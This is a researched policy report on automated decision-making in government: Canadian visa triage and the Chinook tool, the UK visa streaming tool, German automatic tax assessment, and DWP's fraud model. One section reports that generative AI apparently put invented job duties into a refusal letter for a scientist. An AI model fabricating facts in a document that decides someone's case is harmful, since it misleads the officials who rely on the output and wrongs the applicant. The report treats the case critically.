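The officers' rules do not catch the teacher's file, so it passes to a second set of rules, which machine learning derived from thousands of past decisions. These rules sort the remaining files into three tiers. Officers assess eligibility as usual in the two more complex tiers, and the software approves eligibility in the simplest, Tier 1. One feature that can make a file simple is an approval to visit Canada in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The teacher visited in 2019, so the software approves her eligibility. An officer then checks her admissibility, can reconsider her eligibility if something looks wrong, and makes the final decision.

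If the applicant had never travelled, an officer would probably have read her bank statements and looked for evidence that she would go home. Such a review can still end in approval. IRCC states that officers approve most of the visitor record applications that a similar tool refers to them, so most of those reviews have the same result as an automatic approval. The department may still be right to hold these applications for review if a wrong approval is much worse than an unnecessary review.

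IRCC says it measures "complexity", but the first set of rules mixes things that add work, such as a missing consent letter, with things that make a refusal more likely, such as a conviction. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of released government records, describes the tiers in the 2017 Chinese pilot as low, medium and high risk. IRCC now uses milder terms, but an officer still has some grounds for thinking of a referred file as suspect.

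### How the learned rules work

The second set of rules is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The first question might be whether the applicant has visited before, and the next whether she has a job. Each path ends in a "leaf", a group of past applications with the same answers. If officers approved nearly everyone in a leaf, the path to it can become a rule for approving eligibility. The software tries millions of combinations of features to find such paths. Meurrens Law describes the reliability of each rule as its "confidence threshold", but neither it nor IRCC's published descriptions give a value.

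The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the method in 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". They praised the tree for its transparency and endorsed retraining it every three months. They also recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks, which can find patterns that a tree misses. IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

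The training data contained few refusals, which made it harder to train a useful model. Suppose officers approved 9,500 of 10,000 past applications. A model that predicted approval for everyone would be right 95% of the time but useless for sorting. The review discusses under-sampling, a common remedy in which analysts discard many of the approved files so that refusals make up a larger share of the training data. If they keep 500 approvals alongside the 500 refusals, the tree can be accurate only by distinguishing between the two groups.

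Under-sampling also distorts the probabilities. A leaf with 190 approvals and 10 refusals in the full data has an approval rate of 95%. If the analysts keep one approval in 19, the leaf has 10 of each and its approval rate appears to be 50%. A department that wants to approve only above a certain probability must first correct this distortion or set the threshold using data that has not been under-sampled.

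The review dates from 2018, which limits its value. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which came into force in 2019. The reviewers also could not have examined the model for the rest of the world, which did not start until 2022. Their opinion is good evidence that the method was sound for the first models, but weak evidence about a model for applicants from well over a hundred other countries, some of which send few applications to train it on.

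### Which tools learn and which do not

IRCC's inventory, *Uses of technology across the department*, separates tools that use only officers' rules from those that also use advanced analytics, its term for rules derived by machine learning. Much public criticism instead treats all of the department's software as artificial intelligence.

| Applications | Source of the rules | What the software can approve |
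|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from abroad | officers and machine learning | eligibility |
| Visitor records | officers and machine learning | eligibility |
| Spouses and partners, in Canada or abroad | officers and machine learning | eligibility of sponsor and applicant |
| Work permit extensions and post-graduation permits | officers only | eligibility |
| International Experience Canada work permits | officers only | eligibility |
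| Privately sponsored refugees | officers only | the sponsor's part |
| Electronic travel authorisations | officers only | the whole application |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | officers only | the whole application |

The systems in the last two rows can approve an application without an officer, and both use only hand-written rules. The department thus gives the most authority to the simplest software, which makes sense if it wants to be able to explain each approval.

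The table omits study permits because the tool for new applications only sorts them for officers, using officers' rules. The latest expansion of automated approval is a model for approving eligibility in study permit extensions. The Government of Canada released an impact assessment for it on 12 November 2025. The minister's note of February 2026 mentions further exploration of AI but no new tool for approving applications this year.

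IRCC also flags risk with its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, which looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud, such as forged documents. The department uses those patterns to choose new applications for further verification. To guard against refusals based on a flag alone, it does not pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide. But verification takes time, and the officer learns the results. An honest applicant who resembles past fraudsters may therefore wait longer, even if the officer sees no flag on the file.

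### The impact assessment

Canadian departments must complete a questionnaire about an automated decision system before they use it. The total score places the system on one of four impact levels. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) records that the department published its visitor-visa assessment on 21 January 2022, with a result of level 2, or "moderate". Das and colleagues count 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a long written answer, and 41 about measures to reduce it. The assessment refers to bias tests and other documents that are not public.

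In the same assessment, IRCC rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" on the grounds that the software only sorts files and approves eligibility. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for in-Canada work permits shows this reasoning more fully. It covers a system with no machine learning that scored 52 points and was also rated level 2. The department answered yes when asked whether the stakes of the decisions are very high, but it said the decision would have little to no effect on rights, health and economic interests because the tools cannot refuse anyone.

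One of the two answers is about the decision and the other is about the tool. A work permit matters a great deal to the applicant, so the stakes of the decision are high. The tool makes only the favourable part of the decision, so the department reasoned that it adds no harm. But the form asks about the effect of the decision. The low rating is right only if officers treat referred files exactly as they would have before the tool existed.

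In a similarly odd pair of answers, IRCC stated that the algorithm would not be a trade secret, which added no points, but explained elsewhere in the form that it may not disclose the rules to the public. It can defend both statements because secrecy for commercial reasons differs from secrecy to prevent fraud, but the distinction does not help an applicant who wants to know the rules.

### Speed and quality checks

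IRCC's best-known figure is that its system assesses the eligibility of non-complex visitor-visa files 87% faster. Eligibility is only one step in processing a file, and the department doesn't say how long that step took before. Suppose an officer once spent ten minutes on eligibility and ten on admissibility. If "87% faster" means 87% less time, eligibility now takes 1.3 minutes and the whole file takes 11.3 instead of 20, a saving of 43.5%. There is no saving on complex files. The figure also doesn't measure how long applicants wait, because most of a wait of several months is time in a queue.

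The department spent about $15 million over five years on advanced analytics, mainly on salaries, hardware and software. That total covers more than visitor visas, so it cannot be compared with the officer time saved.

To check for errors, IRCC sends some files that the software would approve to officers for a full review. The parliamentary committee puts the share at 10% of Tier 1 applications each day. If the software approved 1,000 files a day, officers would recheck about 2,200 in a month of 22 working days, and an error rate of 1% would produce about 22 disagreements. The department should therefore have a good estimate of how often its officers would have refused someone whom the software found eligible. It has described the check in several documents without giving the result.

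Even a published result would need careful interpretation. An officer who knows that the software approved a file may be inclined to agree with it. Unlike DWP's random control group, the check covers only files that the software would approve, where any error is likely to favour the applicant. A sample of Tier 1 files cannot reveal whether officers wrongly refused eligible applicants in Tier 3. To find those errors, the department would have to select refused files at random and have other officers decide them again without seeing the tier or the first decision.

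### Whether sorting can harm an applicant

IRCC's argument that triage does no harm is partly persuasive. Software that can approve applications but not refuse them spares some people a long review, and officers review the rest as they would have without it. In the work permit assessment, IRCC adds that faster approvals free officers for other cases, so all applications move faster.

Whether applicants in the slower tiers benefit depends on how the saved time is used. They gain if officers spend it on complex files, but the gain can disappear if more people apply or the department employs fewer officers. According to the 2026 note, staffing reductions at IRCC are not linked to AI tools. Whatever the cause, fewer staff would leave less time for complex files. Even with the technology, according to the note, processing time will depend heavily on how complex a file is.

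Evidence about slow routes comes mostly from witnesses. Vishal Ghai of Voices4Families, a group for couples in the sponsorship system, told the parliamentary committee that a standard application for someone under 30 took 12 months, while one flagged as "complex" had no time frame. His group had seen cases flagged because of a couple's ages, cultural or religious differences, or an earlier divorce. He added that interviews could take years to schedule and were often brief. His testimony shows how a complexity label can affect a family, but not that software applied the label, because officers were also classifying cases this way. IRCC says that officers approve the vast majority of the spousal applications in its "Standard Bin", the slower of two groups for couples in Canada.

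A learned model tends to reproduce past bias, which could affect who gets automatic approval. If officers used to refuse honest applicants from one region too often, fewer people there would have a previous visit on record, which is one route to automatic approval. The model would also find fewer combinations of features that reliably led to approval. Because the tool only approves applications, those affected would face a longer process rather than an automatic refusal. Gideon Christian, another witness, argued that an algorithm also makes such bias harder to identify. IRCC checks its rules for discriminatory effects, and the committee accepted that the department's safeguards might be enough, but it recommended an independent assessment because outsiders cannot see the data.

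An application's triage route may also influence the officer who reviews it. According to Das and colleagues, the visitor-visa assessment states that officers do not learn the rules or receive the system's analysis. For work permits, officers do get a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application. Their manual describes the bins as administrative, with no guidance about risk, and IRCC trains officers not to let the result influence them. Withholding the result is a stronger protection than asking officers to ignore it, but an officer who has to assess eligibility can still tell that the software did not approve it.

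New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports further objections from immigration lawyers. Yameena Ansari points out that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification. The records applicants can obtain have no simple entry showing whether the software was used. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures that suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application, and argues that an officer with a high-risk file will look for reasons to refuse it.

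An average of two minutes is very little time for a file containing bank statements, an employer's letter and a travel history, but it can hide a large difference between tiers. If 60% of files took one minute because the software had already approved eligibility, and the other 40% took three, the average would be 1.8 minutes, though even three minutes is short for such a file. The department could show whether review times differ in this way by publishing the time for each tier.

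IRCC replies that its tools are "primarily rules-based", work under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions. It says that it trains officers to assess everyone fairly and consistently whatever their country of origin, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. The claim that the tools do not make decisions is accurate for refusals, but it is hard to accept in full because the department's own inventory lists them under "Automated decision making" and two of them can approve an entire application. Reconsideration lets an applicant contest a refusal, but not the months spent on the slower route before it.

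### What applicants know

Das and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, compared the department's account with the experience of applicants. They read the impact assessment and the peer review, then collected 3,227 posts, dated June 2021 to September 2025, from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. A program grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, and the researchers closely read the three that dealt specifically with visitor visas.

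One post described a friend who had applied for a transit visa to spend about four hours in Canada on the way to Japan. He reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stopover. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel, and the poster could not tell how much would have been enough. Other people compared waiting times as the official estimate rose from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused wondered whether to apply again before her baby arrived in November or wait until the next year.

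The study's main finding is that the department's transparency does not extend to applicants. A decision tree may be easy for an auditor to read, but applicants have to guess the required bank balance from the outcomes of other people's applications. People in common situations can guess more accurately than people in unusual ones. The researchers add that this guesswork may encourage applicants to tailor or misstate their circumstances, which would give officers more to verify and slow the queue further.

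The evidence is weaker than the number of posts suggests. The three visitor-visa clusters made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts. Deleted posts were missing, and people who were approved quickly have less reason to post. The researchers treat the posts as individual accounts, not as representative opinion. None of the posters could know which tier the software had put them in. The transit passenger might have received the same letter in 2015, before the software existed. The study is convincing about what applicants do not know, but it cannot establish whether triage caused the refusals and delays they describe.

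### Chinook and the courts

Many complaints about automated visa decisions concern Chinook, a tool that began as an Excel spreadsheet and shows information from many applications on one screen. It does not sort applications into tiers, and IRCC maintains that it neither makes nor recommends decisions. An assistant can use it to record whether documents are present. The officer sees a summary, can open the full file in the main case system, and records a decision. For refusals, Chinook offers standard wording for the reasons. Officers can also ask for "risk indicators" and "local word flags", which then appear beside the applications they match.

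Critics worry that officers read only an application's spreadsheet row instead of its full file. A departmental project list from January 2020 included a task to let officers "bulk refuse" applications with Chinook, though the list does not explain what that meant in practice. The parliamentary committee obtained refusal rates for 2021. The last column below is calculated from the other three, assuming that they all cover the same applications.

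| Application | Share processed with Chinook | Refused with Chinook | Refused overall | Implied refusals without Chinook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study permit | 14% | 51% | 40% | 38% |
| Visitor visa | 20% | 42% | 26% | 22% |
| Work permit | 7% | 20% | 13% | 12% |

For visitor visas, the refusal rate with Chinook was almost double the implied rate without it. The committee warned against comparing these rates directly, because officers used Chinook only for applications from abroad, while the overall figures include people already in Canada. Applicants from abroad may be refused more often whatever software officers use. A fairer comparison would use similar applications at the same visa office in the months before and after it adopted Chinook. The committee also found that IRCC did not seem to give Chinook the rigorous quality checks it gives its triage models. Chinook is simpler, but it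 affects what officers read when they refuse an application, so there is a good case for checking it at least as closely.

Canadian judges have declined to treat the use of Chinook as a fault in itself. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, trace the rulings from 2023 onwards. In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. The court set aside a refusal in *Safarian*, where the notes were largely stock phrases and the reasoning was illogical. It also set aside the refusal in *Mehrara*, where the officer had doubted a study plan without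 addressing detailed evidence in its favour.

This test is sensible for a court but hard on applicants who suspect the software, because they must connect the tool to a particular error, and the material that might prove the connection may no longer exist. The judge in *Mehrara* cautioned that systematically deleting what Chinook generates may not be best practice, particularly where risk indicators are present. Meurrens Law reports that in the 2021 pilot for spousal applications, the department also purged the triage reports after use.

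### A refusal with invented job duties

Generative AI, software that writes text, raises a different problem because it can make up facts. In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was working at McMaster University. The refusal letter said her duties did not match the Canadian experience she claimed, but the duties it listed were not hers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), which drew on reporting by the Toronto Star. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset summarizing the Star's report, lists wiring control circuits and building robot panels among them. The Star believed it was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in connection with a refusal.

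The minister's note from the same month states that IRCC does not allow generative AI in support of decisions on applications, but it also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses. If a summary of an applicant's work reaches the officer who decides, it supports the decision, regardless of how the policy describes it. The published accounts do not establish exactly how the false duties got into the letter.

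One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one involved neither the visitor-visa tool nor a triage tier. It does show that having a person make every refusal may do little to protect applicants. An officer who compared the summary with Adé's file would have seen that Adé was a scientist, not an electrician as the letter said. The safeguard depends on the officer opening the file, and lawyers question whether officers using Chinook do so.

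### The British traffic lights

When the Canadian committee recommended an independent assessment in 2022, it asked the government to study the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, both of which had suspended algorithmic systems over discriminatory biases. The Home Office had used the British system, a visa "streaming tool", since 2015. It rated each application green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk, partly on the basis of nationality, and an official then made the decision. Unlike the Canadian visitor-visa tool, it approved nobody automatically, so in form it was a sort-and-sign system. But the official saw a rating of the applicant's risk, whereas a neutral sorting tool would only have placed the application in a queue.

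The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines the Home Office's work, reported on the rating system in 2017 after visiting visa operations in Croydon and Istanbul. Officials granted nearly all the applications rated green and only about half of those rated red. Their daily targets were higher for green cases than for red. The inspector warned that officials could in practice treat the rating as the decision and look for evidence to confirm it.

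The gap in grant rates fits two explanations. The tool may have been good at picking out weak applications, which officials then rightly refused. Or the red label may have persuaded officials to refuse people they would have approved under a green one. To tell these apart, the Home Office would have had to show the same file to some officials with a red label and to others with a green one, and compare their decisions. Neither the British inspection nor the Canadian records contain such a test. The daily targets make the two explanations even harder to separate, because red and green files also received different amounts of time.

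Using nationality could also make the ratings self-reinforcing. Suppose two countries each send 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are ineligible. Officials scrutinise the first country's applicants closely and catch 80 of the 100. They check the second country's applicants quickly and catch 40. The records show twice as many bad applications from the first country, though the true number is the same. If the Home Office uses these records to update its ratings, the first country keeps its red rating and its applicants keep getting closer scrutiny.

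The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and law, arguing that its use of nationality was unlawful race discrimination. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, but that August it agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, with nationality removed in the meantime. No judge ruled on the claim, so the withdrawal does not establish that the tool was unlawful.

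Its successor is called the Complexity Application Routing Solution, and the stated purpose has changed from risk to complexity, as in Canada. The inspectorate looked at the new routing in 2022 and 2023, but the system's status in 2026 is unclear. What the rules measure matters more than the name. If complexity depends on features that are much more common among some nationalities than others, the same applicants can end up in the slower queue even if the software doesn't use nationality.

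## Official records: automatic tax assessment in Germany

German tax software can issue a binding income tax assessment without an official reading the return, whereas the British streaming tool left every visa decision to an official. The Länder, Germany's 16 federal states, run the tax offices and develop much of their software together in a programme called KONSENS. Audit courts in several Länder have reopened individual tax files to check how the system works, and have published the error rates they found. IRCC has not published error rates for its visa software.

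### What the Fiscal Code allows

Using figures for 2006 to 2009, the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit court, found that even with checks by officials, tax offices still could not guarantee that employees' taxes were assessed lawfully. It also found that tax office staff were under at least as much pressure as in 2006. A law of July 2016 adapted the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung) to automation from 2017.

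Section 155(4) of the Code allows tax offices to issue, correct and withdraw assessments entirely by software if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. They may base these decisions on the information they hold and on what the taxpayer has declared.

Section 88(5) lets the authorities use a risk management system to decide which cases need further checks. Any such system must meet four minimum conditions:

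- it selects enough cases at random for officials to examine in full;
- officials examine whatever the system flags;
- officials can pick out other cases for a full examination;
- the authorities regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose.

Alongside these conditions, tax offices have an older duty to investigate the facts on their own initiative, including facts that favour the taxpayer (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the federal parliament's research service, *Desk audit under German tax procedure law*, 2026). They may take general experience and cost-effectiveness into account when deciding how far to investigate. The Code thus permits the kind of comparison used in Chow's rule, between the cost of a review and the loss it prevents, but it sets no figure for either.

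Taxpayers can also bring in an official themselves. Under section 150(7), a return that could lead to an automatic assessment must include a field for information that the taxpayer thinks calls for an official. An entry there counts as cause to involve one under section 155(4), so the software is not allowed to finish the case alone. The official need not be senior, since the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*, an English translation of the 2017 text, defines a public official to include anyone assigned to carry out public administration.

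The free-text field gives taxpayers a stronger right than any that Canadian visa applicants have, but it helps only people who know what it is for. Members of Baden-Württemberg's state parliament asked the finance ministry whether taxpayers could have a person intervene. In its reply, the ministry referred to general information on the tax offices' websites and to data protection rights, but did not mention the field (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026).

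### One return through the filter

*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rhineland-Palatinate audit court (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes how the state's tax offices process returns like that of Miriam, an invented employee in Mainz, the state capital. Her employer, pension fund and health insurer have sent the tax office their own figures. She claims €1,900 for travel to work and attaches no receipts, because taxpayers now mostly have to keep their evidence rather than submit it.

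The risk filter checks a taxpayer's data for signs that the state might lose tax. An item the taxpayer has never declared before, or a figure far from last year's, can trigger a flag. If the filter finds nothing, the software can issue the assessment without an official seeing the return.

If Miriam also declares rent from a flat for the first time, the filter flags the rent and sends the case to an official, who is generally supposed to check only the flagged items. Her travel claim may be accepted unread even though an official is reviewing her return. A referral in the Canadian visitor-visa system leads to a full assessment of eligibility, whereas a German referral may cover a single line of the tax return.

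An official must examine the entire return if the system selects it at random, whatever the filter found. Rhineland-Palatinate selected 3% of returns this way until it cut the share to 2%, the level in the other Länder, from the 2018 tax year. Officials can also block automatic assessment by recording a point that needs checking in a taxpayer's file, according to *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), the annual report of Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof.

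Sources disagree on whether the filter uses artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* presumed that it did, and a University of Antwerp summary says German assessment uses machine learning. In a January 2026 reply, the finance ministry of Baden-Württemberg denied using AI to process returns automatically. The ministry's account is newer and first-hand, but it covers only one state. The Bavarian description is also consistent with hand-written rules, since it mentions value limits and tolerances rather than learned scores.

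### How many returns no official reads

The available figures differ in year and in what they count:

| Land | Year | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 2020 | 37.3% | returns without a flag, which the software usually assesses automatically |
| Berlin | 2020 | 14.8% | income tax cases assessed automatically |
| Berlin | 2024 | 25.3% | income tax cases assessed automatically |
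| Baden-Württemberg | 2025 | 18% | cases processed fully automatically |

Berlin's share was only 4.35% in 2016, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (2025), a reply from the city's government to a member of its parliament. The share has risen every year since. Bavaria's share of returns without flags hardly changed between 2017 and 2020, and fell slightly in 2020.

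Much of the variation probably comes from differences among taxpayers. In Bavaria, 51.0% of returns in the employee units had no flag in 2020, compared with 16.6% in the general units, which handle business income. In Berlin, the automatic assessment rate in 2024 ranged from 19.8% at the Zehlendorf district office to 32.9% at Marzahn-Hellersdorf. Berlin's offices introduce new software at about the same time, so different software versions are unlikely to explain the range. The government did not explain it in its reply.

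Changes in the law also create work for officials. Berlin listed more than twenty statutes since 2016 that had added checks, at least for a time, including tax relief for energy-saving work on homes. It does not measure how much any of them reduced automation, and it has not installed the KONSENS module for analysing the share of assessments made automatically because it lacks staff.

Nationwide comparisons are difficult because each Land controls its own data. The federal government said, in answer to a parliamentary question about tax-office staffing, that it publishes only national totals and needs the consent of the Länder to release their individual figures (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

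A higher share of automatically assessed returns does not show that the filter works better, because raising every value limit would also increase the share. Somebody would have to check returns that the filter had passed to find the errors it missed.

### Random cases that officials barely checked

The random cases are supposed to provide that check. Rhineland-Palatinate handles more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so selecting 2% yields about 26,000 cases. That is more than enough to estimate how often the filter misses errors, provided that officials find them.

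The audit court examined 488 randomly selected cases as part of a wider sample of 1,164 assessments from four tax offices. It found faults in 293 of the 488, or 60%. These faults left tax too low by at least €175,000 net, or about €360 per randomly selected case. Officials made inquiries in only one case in five, and they accepted doubtful claims about commuting distance that a simple check would have settled.

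The 60% includes cases in which officials had not clarified the facts well enough, so it is not the share of wrong tax bills. Four offices are also too few to estimate the loss across the Land. But the auditors could see no difference in thoroughness between random cases and ordinary flagged ones, which undermines the use of random cases to test the filter. An official who looks only at the flagged items in a random case will find no errors anywhere else, and the filter will then appear from the records to miss very little.

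The damage extends beyond one Land because joint working groups of the federal government and the Länder use the results to adjust the filter's rules, and most of the analyses they rely on come from random cases. The tax authority replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it trained them, and that they had since been changing more returns. Better checking should produce more changes, but a year with worse returns could too.

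The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's supreme audit office, found a similar problem. The Bavarian tax authority's own inspectors criticised the handling of 34% of 349 randomly selected cases between 2018 and 2020. The auditors faulted 16 of another 20, but they had chosen these from returns with deductions for supporting relatives, so the 34% is the better guide to cases in general. They also reported that nobody recorded how much tax was collected or refunded because of the flags. Officials in Bavaria had more than eight million flags to work through for 2020, without data on which kinds were worth the time. The auditors concluded that the system's evaluation did not meet the statutory requirement. The finance ministry disagreed, saying that the Länder continuously evaluated and improved the system.

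Some tax offices in North Rhine-Westphalia have special units where a second person checks random cases. The Bavarian auditors recommended considering the same. According to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the ministry dropped the idea in November 2022 because no evidence from across the Länder showed that such units improved quality. The auditors replied that no such evidence could exist if only one Land had them. Two years later the ministry reported that it had covered the subject in training sessions, and in June 2025 the auditors said their concerns had largely been met.

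Their verdict is surprisingly generous. In 2022 they had written that raising staff awareness had failed to improve matters, and the ministry's remedy was to raise awareness again. The follow-up gives no new fault rate, so nobody outside the administration can tell whether officials now examine random cases properly.

Automatically generated checklists can also go unread. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Denkschrift 2024* (2024) criticised tax offices for not following up enough on three digital lists of items awaiting staff action. These lists are separate from the risk filter, but both depend on the same officials having time to act on prompts.

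Poor checking also weakens random selection as a deterrent. Someone who overclaims every year for ten years but stays below the filter's limits has about an 18% chance that the 2% selection will pick at least one of the returns. The chance of discovery is lower if the official who reviews a selected return doesn't ask for receipts.

### Officials who set the strictness of the filter

In Bavaria, officials also influence how strictly the software checks a taxpayer. Since 2016, officials throughout the state have placed taxpayers in three risk classes. Medium-risk returns go through the regular filter. High-risk returns go through the same filter but are flagged for intensive examination. Low-risk returns go through a minimum filter, which shares 73% of its rules with the regular filter and differs from it mainly in value limits and tolerances.

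The classes are meant to add officials' knowledge of a person's past conduct, but the class depended heavily on the office. Among 507 employee units, the share of cases in the low-risk class ranged from zero to 62.5%, and the five highest shares all came from one tax office. Two people with the same return could face different filters because they lived in different districts.

The risk classes also matched known problems poorly. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof examined 88 taxpayers whose tax fraud investigations had ended in 2019. Officials had put three in the high-risk class and stored a point to check for four more, but five were in the low-risk class. Another group consisted of 890 cases in which officials had made corrections worth more than €2,000 in tax in each of three successive years. Only 8% of these were in the high-risk class, and 6% were in the low-risk class. Among taxpayers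 whose returns had needed no change for three years, 93% were still in the medium class. Most officials seem to have left taxpayers in the class they were already in.

A low-risk label can also sustain itself, much as the British nationality ratings could, because the minimum filter gives officials fewer flags to act on. Bavaria could have measured this effect by running the same returns through both filters, but its tax authority said this would need extensive technical preparation. In March 2024, the authority approved a task to compare the medium and low classes.

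The auditors wanted the risk classes suspended until the authority had determined whether they were worth the cost. The ministry denied that the two filters endangered equal taxation. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz reached a view similar to the auditors' in *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021). It found that the lack of rules for the classes endangered equal taxation and that classification by officials took too much effort.

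### Secrecy and outside testing

Section 88(5) forbids the authorities to publish details of the system if publication could endanger equal and lawful taxation. For example, if taxpayers knew that the filter ignored work expenses below a limit of €1,500 (an invented figure), claims of €1,490 would become much more common, and officials would see few of them.

Although the limits are secret, a tax adviser who files 500 returns a year can learn from the office's queries which claims attract attention, an advantage that an employee who files one return lacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes that the Code also restricts the right under European data protection law to ask how the system works. The chapter describes control as the greatest challenge if such systems use AI, because risk assessments in other fields have contained fundamental errors. The Bavarian findings support control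 even where no AI is used, since hand-written rules and officials' own judgements produced the unequal treatment there.

The argument against publishing the limits is convincing, but outsiders could still test the filter. The Bavarian auditors compared two filters, counted the rules common to both and reported the results without disclosing any limits. Researchers bound to confidentiality could do the same, and could publish how much tax the filter misses for each type of income. They could also examine whether some kinds of taxpayer receive many flags that lead to nothing, which the audit courts largely did not study.

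### Correcting an assessment, and what a missed error costs

A taxpayer can object to an automatic assessment within one month, free of charge, as if an official had prepared it. The tax office must then re-examine the whole case. It may also raise the tax, but only after warning the taxpayer, who can then withdraw the objection.

The tax office should normally let taxpayers comment before it departs significantly from their return to their disadvantage. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note an exception for data that a body such as an employer must report electronically. If Miriam's employer reports €3,000 too much in wages, she may first learn of the error from the assessment. Defenders of the Estonian unemployment fund's refusals without a hearing relied on the same trust in other people's records. Miriam has a remedy, but she must read the notice closely and act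 within one month.

Errors in the taxpayer's favour are less likely to come to light because she has no reason to object, although the law requires her to tell the tax office if she realises that her return was wrong. If the office issued the assessment subject to later review, as it usually does for businesses, it can reopen it freely. Otherwise it needs a specific legal ground, such as facts it learned only afterwards.

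Leaving such errors alone may still cost less than looking for them. Flagged employee returns in Bavaria brought in an average of €137 in extra tax for 2019, and unflagged returns should bring in less. If a review costs €40 and the official finds all the missing tax, automatic assessment is cheaper as long as the missing tax averages less than €40 a return, or less than €80 if the official finds only half of it. At €40 each, reviewing the 1.97 million unflagged Bavarian returns in 2020 would have cost nearly €79 million. If those returns were missing an average of €10 in tax, the loss would be nearly €20 million.

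The true average is unknown because officials poorly checked the random cases needed to estimate it. The calculation also counts only the state's losses and leaves out unfairness to people who declare everything. The filter looks for signs of lost tax, so it is unlikely to detect a forgotten deduction. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the auditors found more than €184,000 of tax set too low and almost €9,000 set too high. The €9,000 figure probably understates taxpayers' losses, because an unclaimed deduction may leave no trace in the file.

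### The Finnish dividing line

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, allows automatic decisions where the authority has written the rules in advance and the case needs no individual assessment. A case that requires discretion therefore goes to an official, however small the sum, whereas in Germany a doubtful deduction can pass automatically if it stays below the filter's limits.

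In Finland, a person can insist that an official look at their case only after the decision, through administrative review. Germans can do so after the decision, by filing an objection, or before it, by asking in their tax return. To use the earlier option, they have to foresee that the software will get something wrong.

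## Statistical audits: who is flagged and how often the flag is right

German audit courts found errors by reopening files, but most agencies know the right answer only for cases that a reviewer examined. Under risk flagging, the software selects those cases. Suppose software scores 10,000 requests for a benefit, flags 500 and pays the other 9,500. Reviewers refuse 60 of the 500. The agency knows that 12% of flags ended in a refusal, but it doesn't know how many of the paid requests were fraudulent. If 1% were, the software missed 95 frauds, and if 5% were, it missed 475.

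An agency can estimate how many frauds its software missed by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged requests and find 10 frauds, the best estimate is that the software missed 95. This estimate is rough, because finding 10 frauds in the sample is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 45 to 175. The rarer the fraud, the more honest people the agency has to review to measure it. Reviewers also have to check the sample properly, which many German officials did not do with randomly selected tax returns.

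Without such a group, the gap widens when the agency retrains its software. The new training data comes from the flagged cases, so it contains few examples of any type of fraud that the old model never flagged, and the new model has little chance to learn to detect that fraud.

Random samples also produce the national estimates of benefit fraud. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP samples five or six benefits a year, and that sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26. Overpayments were 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, down from 9.7% a year earlier. These are shares of money, so they do not show what share of claims were wrong. DWP sometimes records claimant error when a claimant has misreported income from another benefit, even though DWP's own records contain the right figure. The head of the National Audit Office has objected to this since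 2018-19 and counts such cases as official error.

### The Universal Credit Advances model

A Universal Credit advance is repayable and can be as large as the claimant's first payment. DWP used to interview every applicant before paying an advance. After it opened online applications, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP introduced the model in 2021 as one of several controls.

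The model is a classifier, trained on the outcomes of past requests, that uses details of a new claim to estimate the probability that the advance is fraudulent. Employees review the high-scoring requests before any money is paid, along with control cases that DWP draws at random from requests the model rated low-risk. They do not see the scores or know whether the model flagged a request. Claimants can ask again after a refusal, which does not decide their underlying claim for Universal Credit.

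Hiding the score is a better safeguard than anything in the British visa system, where officials saw a red, amber or green rating on every file. Employees can't defer to a score they can't see, but they still read many of the facts used to calculate it, and those facts may make them suspicious too.

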